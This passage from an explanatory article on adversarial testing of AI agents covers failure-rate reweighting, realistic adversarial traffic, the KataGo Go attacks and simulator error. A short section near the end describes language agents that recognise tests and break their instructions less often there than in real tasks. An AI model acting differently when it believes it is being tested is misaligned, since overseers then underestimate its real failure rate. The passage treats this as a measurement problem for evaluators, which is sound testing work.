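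The tester also needs to vary the conditions slightly. One exact combination of slope, speed and position will almost never recur, so how often a failure would occur naturally depends on the size of the surrounding region of failures. Warner and colleagues moved the point where a vehicle cut in front of the truck by 5 metres in either direction, and all 200 new runs ended in a collision. But the trained adversary was still generating the errors, so the result shows that its attack works nearby without showing that ordinary errors would cause crashes there.

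A car can also pass one test and fail a very similar one. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, Autoware got stuck at a roundabout only when another vehicle was in a very particular position. Widely spaced tests could easily miss a fault like that. Liu and colleagues space their tests more closely where the cases are harder, but they assume that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones.

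Next, the tester can reweight the results by natural frequency, which requires keeping the successes as well as the failures. Suppose a new test of the lander has 500 flights to steep sites, all of which crash, and 500 to other sites, of which four crash. The lander forecasts 99% every time but succeeds in only 49.6% of flights. Steep sites make up 0.2% of natural flights and 50% of the test, so their weight is 0.002/0.5 = 0.004. The weight for other sites is 0.998/0.5 = 1.996. The estimated natural failure rate is

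(500 × 0.004 + 4 × 1.996)/1,000 ≈ 0.01,

which agrees with the forecast. The estimate is imprecise, because most of it comes from only four crashes. If the search didn't record how likely it was to choose each scenario, the tester can't calculate the weights and should not report a natural rate.

Reweighting also hides the problem on steep ground, so the report needs to give the results for each class as well.

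| Landing site | Forecast | Success rate | Share of natural flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 99% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Other | 99% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| All, reweighted | 99% | 99.0% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues report results separately for each set situation. Autoware had no collisions in the 36 cases where another vehicle cut in front of it, but it had one in 79% of cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. The researchers chose these cases to cover several levels of risk, so 79% isn't the natural collision rate for such crossings. Even if the cut-in cases were a random sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as 8%. Confirming a 99% forecast within one class would take about 300 random runs without a failure.

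## What can an unrealistic scenario show?

Reweighting can correct a failure rate only if the tester knows how often each scenario would naturally occur. A scenario that could never occur outside the test gets zero weight, even if the agent fails in it every time. The failure may still reveal a flaw, depending on what is unrealistic about the scenario. The table lists five common problems.

| Problem | Example | What a failure can show | What it can't show |
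|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible input | A Go history that includes a bad move the agent wouldn't have made | The network mishandles that input | That the mistake can arise in a game, or how often |
| No way to succeed | A car swerves across the road too late for anyone to react | Whether the agent forecast the crash | A flaw in the agent's driving |
| Implausible behaviour by others | A driver who crashes on purpose | A flaw, if the agent could have avoided the crash | The failure rate or calibration in ordinary traffic |
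| Simulator error | Tyres that grip less than real ones | A flaw in the simulated agent | That the real machine has the flaw, or what causes it |
| Wrong frequencies | Half of all landing sites are steep | A flaw, and calibration within each class of site | The overall failure rate or calibration, until reweighted |

One test can have several of these problems. Wrong frequencies are the easiest to correct, because reweighting fixes them. The others require a closer look at the scenario itself.

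### A Go position with an impossible past

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from recorded Go games and added one black and one white stone in places where neither should matter. They then asked a Go program for its next move. In one position, KataGo, playing black, had been about to capture a large group of white stones. With the two extra stones on the board, it made a mistake that even an amateur can see, saving four of its own stones and giving up much more territory.

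Lan and colleagues used a stronger program to check that the extra stones were pointless. Each stone had to help its owner no more than passing would, and the program's estimate of who would win had to stay nearly the same. Because the stronger program might also misjudge the altered position, they gave it the best move from the original position as a hint.

One version of the search targeted confidence directly. It succeeded if the tested network's forecast of winning was close to the examiner's on the original board but far from it on the altered one. For example, the examiner might forecast a 90% chance of winning on both boards, while the network's forecast drops from 88% to 30%.

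In 58% of the recorded games, the search found a position where two extra stones made KataGo play a losing move. KataGo was examining 50 continuations per move, which is few by its standards. For networks playing without search, the figure was over 90%. When amateur players reviewed the examples, they agreed in 90% of cases that the program's move was obviously worse.

Wang and colleagues, who trained the adversaries that beat KataGo, object that these inputs are unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the board. One of the two extra stones is KataGo's own, so the history implies that KataGo chose a seemingly poor move on its previous turn, which an opponent can't make it do. Someone who could choose KataGo's moves could win more easily, for example by making it resign.

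The objection rules out reading the 58% as a rate of blunders in real games. The figure would be too high for that anyway, because it counts a game if the search finds even one bad position in it. But the network did make the mistake on the input it received, and either the stones or the strange history could have caused it. A tester could separate the two by giving KataGo the same board with a history in which both stones appeared much earlier. If KataGo still made the mistake, the recent history wouldn't be needed to explain it.

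### How adversarial traffic goes wrong

Much of the research on realistic tests concerns traffic. A program called a generator controls one or more cars in a simulation and earns a reward when the car being tested crashes. If nothing else affects its reward, the generator isn't penalized for crashing its own cars, and its simplest strategy is to drive one straight into the tested car.

In *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi (2019) measured the effect in a simulation of a two-lane coastal road. The tested car followed fixed rules, while the other car learned by reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each car failed in 1,000 episodes. For the tested car, failure included arriving very late as well as crashing.

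| What the other car earned reward for | Tested car failed | Other car failed |
|---|---|---|
| Driving well | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Making the tested car fail | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Both | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Both, with improved training | 78.1% | 2.8% |

The pure attacker nearly always succeeded, but it wrecked itself just as often. Adding a reward for keeping to the centre of the road and arriving quickly made the attacker drive well, but it then hardly attacked. Wachi got both good driving and successful attacks by improving the training. For instance, most of the reward for a failure by the tested car went to actions the attacker took close to it, and the training program sampled failures separately so that the far more common successes didn't crowd them out.

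With the improved training, the tested car failed and the attacking car didn't in at least 75% of episodes. In one of them, the tested car hit a rock while the attacker drove on undamaged. This is a much better test than a deliberate collision, but a low failure rate for the attacker doesn't make its driving plausible, because a driver who regularly forced others off the road without damaging their own car would score just as well.

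*Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning* (Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella, 2024) also rewards the attacker for driving well. Both cars are trained agents on a simulated highway, and the attacker begins as a copy of the tested car, so it can already drive. Each episode starts with the attacker in front and ends if the tested car overtakes it, so the attacker can't ram the tested car from behind, which the tested car couldn't avoid. The attacker caused significantly more collisions than a car acting at random, and further training taught the tested car to avoid them.

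### Using recorded traffic as a guide

Attackers can also do things that no driver would. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes generated cars that spin on the spot or make physically impossible turns to hit the tested car. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) describes cars colliding back to back. To avoid such behavior, its method trains a model to imitate recorded human drivers, then rewards the attacker for actions that the model rates as natural.

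A common way to combine the goals is a weighted sum,

score = w₁ × danger − w₂ × unnaturalness − w₃ × map violations.

Nie and colleagues point out a flaw in this formula. It only deducts points for an impossible path, such as one through a building, so a high danger score can outweigh the deduction. For example, suppose that all the weights are 1 and that two paths are equally natural. A path through a building that earns 10 for danger and loses 6 for leaving the road scores 4, which beats a legal path that scores 3. Nie and colleagues therefore rank every path that obeys the map above every path that doesn't, and use danger and naturalness only to compare legal paths.

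They also train two generators, one that favours danger and one that favours realism, and blend the weights of the two networks:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_real + λθ_adv.

Setting λ to 0 gives the more realistic generator and setting it to 1 gives the more dangerous one. A tester could raise λ gradually to find out how extreme the traffic has to be before the agent fails. But λ isn't a probability, so an agent that starts to fail at 0.7 might meet such traffic every week or never.

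Dyro, Foutter and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Extreme Behavior Generation for Improved AV Testing*, start with a network that predicts how recorded drivers will move. They adjust its weights until the predicted path hits another car, but limit the adjustment so that the path stays realistic. Near the trained weights, a change Δθ worsens the network's fit to recorded traffic by about

½ ΔθᵀHΔθ,

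where the matrix H describes how quickly the fit worsens in each direction. Dyro and colleagues forbid changes in the directions where it worsens fastest and keep the total change below a limit r. They acknowledge that realism is hard to define objectively and offer closeness to the data as a measurable substitute. Since they choose r themselves, the boundary between realistic and unrealistic driving is partly their decision.

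In one of their examples, a car turns right much too wide and hits traffic stopped in the oncoming lane. The scenario is realistic because human drivers do make this mistake. But the collision reveals no flaw in the car that was hit, since a stopped car can do little to avoid it.

### Could anyone have avoided the crash?

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, make this point in general terms: another driver's path can be plausible and still leave the tested car no reasonable way out. They call a scenario φ solvable if at least one policy can get through it safely,

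max over π of J(π, φ) ≥ δ,

where J is the expected return and δ is the lowest return that counts as safe. Unsolvable scenarios also do harm in training. The agent gets the same large penalty whatever it does, so it can't learn which action is better, and it may become overly cautious.

Other researchers build the same requirement into the search. *FREA* (2024) tries to keep the tested car in situations from which it can still avoid a collision, and reports more near misses and far fewer unavoidable crashes. *ScenePilot* (2026) looks for situations that are physically survivable but beyond the ability of the controller under test.

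No one can try every policy, so Mei and colleagues use a rule-based expert driver to judge whether a scenario is solvable. If the expert gets through, the scenario is solvable, but if it crashes, a better driver might still have managed. The check can therefore discard scenarios that reveal real flaws in the agent, especially flaws that the expert shares.

Regret measures how much better the agent could have done. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines it as the best possible policy's return minus the tested policy's return in the same situation. Suppose the lander crashes and its return is −100. If no policy could have done better, the regret is 0. If a good policy would have earned 200, the regret is 300. A search for high regret therefore does not favor hopeless situations.

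*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) applies this to TiZero, a leading agent for simulated football. The search repeatedly alters starting positions and keeps those with high regret. Because the best possible policy is unknown, regret is estimated with a set of reference policies, as how much better a reference policy does against TiZero than TiZero does against itself from the same position. In around 90% of the positions found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero, so a better result was possible from those positions.

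The estimated regret depends on the choice of reference. Several Go programs share KataGo's weakness against rings of stones, so one of them might make the same mistake if used as the reference, and the estimate would be low. A human amateur who can see the danger would be a better reference, despite being a far weaker player.

Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, train a "teacher" to create traffic scenarios that it can solve and a "student" can't. The procedure has three steps:

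1. The teacher controls some of the cars and tries to make the student's cars crash.
2. The simulator repeats the attacking cars' movements exactly, and the teacher drives the student's cars.
3. The teacher earns reward if the student crashed and the teacher didn't, plus a bonus for realistic driving.

Without the bonus, the teacher's reward with one student car is the student's chance of crashing minus the teacher's. An impossible scenario gives a reward of 1 − 1 = 0, an easy one gives 0 − 0 = 0, and one that only the teacher can solve gives 1 − 0 = 1. Because the attackers repeat their movements in the second run, the teacher can't make that run easier for itself.

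Zhang and colleagues prove that once neither side can improve, the student will fail a reasonably realistic, solvable scenario only if every solution looks much less like recorded driving than the crash does. If realism has a weight of β, the log-likelihoods must differ by at least 1/β. With a β of 0.5, every solution must be at least e² (about seven) times less likely than the crash. The proof assumes that the networks can represent any policy, which real networks can't.

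The teacher may also have an advantage that makes a scenario look fairer than it is. Its network receives information about which cars are attacking and which they are targeting, but the student's doesn't. A crash may be avoidable only for a driver who knows that the car on the left is about to swerve. Zhang and colleagues suggest splitting the teacher into an attacker and a demonstrator built like the student, so that the student could in principle learn whatever the demonstrator does.

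What the agent can observe matters even more when testing its confidence. Suppose the lander is just above the ground and falling too fast to stop. Every action leads to a crash, so the agent's regret is 0. If its success predictor still gives a 99% chance of landing, the squared error is 0.98, and this error counts against the predictor because its input included the height and speed. If an unforeseeable gust had caused the crash instead, 99% may have been the right forecast. An unsolvable scenario can therefore test a forecast fairly, as long as the agent could observe the danger when it made the forecast. Removing all unsolvable scenarios would remove the cases in which the right forecast is close to zero.

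### Attacks based on real crashes

*RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses real crashes to decide which attacks are realistic. The researchers started with about 1,000 traffic-camera videos of accidents and reconstructed the road users' paths with image-recognition software. They excluded unclear footage, unavoidable collisions and videos with too little lead-up, which left 144 crashes involving 385 road users.

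They then trained a network to place similar driving behaviour close together on a kind of map. They trained it first on a large set of ordinary driving, in which a manoeuvre counted as unsafe if it made the situation more dangerous than staying in the same lane at the same speed. They then used the crashes to refine the map. To create an attack, a generator produces 32 possible paths for the attacking car. The program keeps the six that come closest to the tested car's earlier paths, then picks the one of those nearest to known unsafe behaviour on the map.

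To judge the result, Stoler and colleagues compared the attackers' accelerations with those of the same cars in the original recordings, using the Wasserstein distance. For two equally large sets of numbers, we can calculate it by sorting both sets and averaging the differences between matching entries:

W = (1/n) Σ |x_i − y_i|.

If the recorded accelerations are −1, 0 and 1 and the generated ones are −4, 0 and 1, the distance is (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1. The distance for yaw, the direction in which the car points, was calculated in the same way.

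Stoler and colleagues added their selection step to two existing generators, CAT and SEAL, and used reinforcement learning to train driving agents on the scenes from each. The last column of the table shows those agents' average success over seven kinds of test scene.

| Generator | Success of tested agents in its scenes | Acceleration distance | Success of agents trained on its scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
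| GOOSE | 42.1% | 0.617 | 31.2% |
| CAT | 32.1% | 0.291 | 36.8% |
| CAT, with real crashes | 39.2% | 0.281 | 40.4% |
| SEAL | 33.2% | 0.160 | 39.8% |
| SEAL, with real crashes | 39.1% | 0.117 | 42.8% |

The original CAT and SEAL made the most dangerous scenes, but agents learned more from the milder versions based on real crashes. In one unaltered scene from a harder test set, an agent trained with the original SEAL overreacted to a merging car and hit a different vehicle, while the agent trained with the milder version got through.

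Milder scenes aren't always better for training, though. GOOSE's were the mildest, and its agents did worse than agents trained with no attacker, which averaged 36.1%. Across the five generators, the success of the trained agents has a rank correlation of only 0.1 with the danger of the scenes, but 0.9 with realistic acceleration. With so few generators, this is only a hint that realism matters more than danger.

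The improvement from real crashes is also modest. Stoler and colleagues report an average gain of 9.2%, but this is relative to the original success rates and amounts to three or four percentage points. Results often varied by that much between training runs. The agents crashed about as often as before and improved mainly by leaving the road less often. Even the best group succeeded in only 55.5% of unaltered scenes, so the gain might be larger or smaller for better drivers.

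### What the realism distances miss

Only the acceleration distance separates the five generators. The yaw distance is nearly the same for all of them, between 0.135 and 0.138, and is 0.134 for ordinary scenes with no attack.

Both distances also leave out what the other cars are doing. Gentle braking is harmless on an empty road but dangerous if another car is a metre behind, even though the acceleration is the same. An attacker could use only ordinary accelerations and still time every movement to cause a crash.

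The choice of comparison also matters, because the recordings show everyday driving, whereas people who are about to crash often brake hard or swerve. An exact copy of a real crash could therefore be a large distance from the recordings and look unrealistic. A small distance also doesn't show whether the tested car could have avoided the crash or how often such a crash would happen.

Stoler and colleagues acknowledge that the distances don't measure the quality of the interaction, so they also classified the collisions by cause and angle. Compared with SEAL alone, their version produced more near misses, more collisions initiated by the tested car, and more glancing blows in place of direct hits. However, the tested car in this comparison repeated its recorded path and couldn't react, so the results are a poor guide to what a trained agent would do in the same scene.

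### When the simulator is wrong

Even with realistic traffic, a failure may come from the simulator. Yu and Liu separate two sources of error. The first is a wrong setting, such as too little friction, which better measurements can correct. The second is the error that remains when every setting is right, because the simulator leaves out some physical effect or because the robot's sensors gave faulty data about the place being simulated. In one test, they drove a robot with a broken wheel axle on snow. If a simulator models an intact axle, no friction setting will fully reproduce how that robot moves.

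One check is to replay simulated failures in a different simulator or on a test track. A second simulator is cheaper, but it may share the first one's errors, for example if both use the same model of a tyre. The tester also needs to replay successes. Suppose a car fails on the track in 30 of 50 scenes that it failed in simulation, and in 5 of 50 that it passed. If the simulated failure rate is 5%, the estimated real rate is

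0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 12.5%.

Most of the real failures happen in scenes where the agent succeeded in simulation. Someone who replayed only the simulated failures would miss these, find that 40% of the simulated failures were false alarms, and might conclude that the real failure rate was 3%, which is too low.

Another check is to run several policies both in simulation and in reality and correlate their success rates. Suppose three robot policies succeed 90%, 70% and 50% of the time in simulation and 60%, 40% and 20% of the time in reality. The correlation is perfect, so the simulator is a reliable way to choose the best policy. But a forecast calibrated in simulation would be 30 percentage points too high for all three. Learned video simulators, in which a network generates the camera images that should follow each movement of the robot, can also overestimate success. If the network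 learned mostly from successful recordings, it may show an object rising with the gripper when a real one would have slipped.

Whether confidence transfers is therefore a separate question from whether success does. Zhang and colleagues trained their traffic in a simple simulator and then used it in a detailed one that also simulates the sensors. A driving system trained on the resulting data reached its goal more often and crashed less than one trained on scenes from other adversarial methods. This is good evidence that useful scenarios can carry over between simulators, but it concerns success, not forecasts of success. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues moved a success predictor for OpenVLA from simulated tasks to a real arm, where it did little better than chance at ranking the arm's runs. The robot and the tasks changed along with the physics, so the simulator may not be the only cause.

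### When the agent can recognise a test

Language agents may also recognise a test from clues such as invented company names or an inbox with only three messages. Suppose an agent breaks its instructions in 10% of real tasks but in only 1% of tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60% of the tests and treats the rest as real, the measured rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%, less than half the real one. Reweighting the tasks wouldn't help, because the agent acts differently in the same task when it recognises it as a test.

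Testers can make such clues rarer by building tests from records of real work. They can also run the same task with and without a clue and compare the agent's actions and stated confidence. A difference shows that the clue matters. If there is no difference, the agent may still be responding to another clue that appears in both versions.

### Why odd scenarios are still worth testing

A strange scenario can still disprove the claim that an agent never makes a certain mistake. A single failure is enough, even if the scenario is rare or looks unnatural, provided that the input was possible and the agent could have done better. Strange scenarios can also lead to more realistic ones. Wang and colleagues say that their project was inspired by an artificial Go position that one of them had designed to confuse KataGo.

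Their own first attack met the same kind of objection they had raised against the two extra stones. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Lan and colleagues replied that this worked only because of a scoring rule people don't normally use that way, and that KataGo had won by a realistic count. The objection doesn't apply to the later cyclic attack, which captures KataGo's stones outright.

The cyclic attack also looks odd, but people have learned to use it. The Go expert who copied it from the adversary's games beat even versions of KataGo and Leela Zero that examined 100,000 positions per move. Others have since used it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

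Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness. An estimate based on those games would have put its natural frequency near zero. But the frequency depends on what opponents know and can rise as soon as someone publishes the attack. The positions with two extra stones can't become more common in this way, because opponents can't place KataGo's stones.
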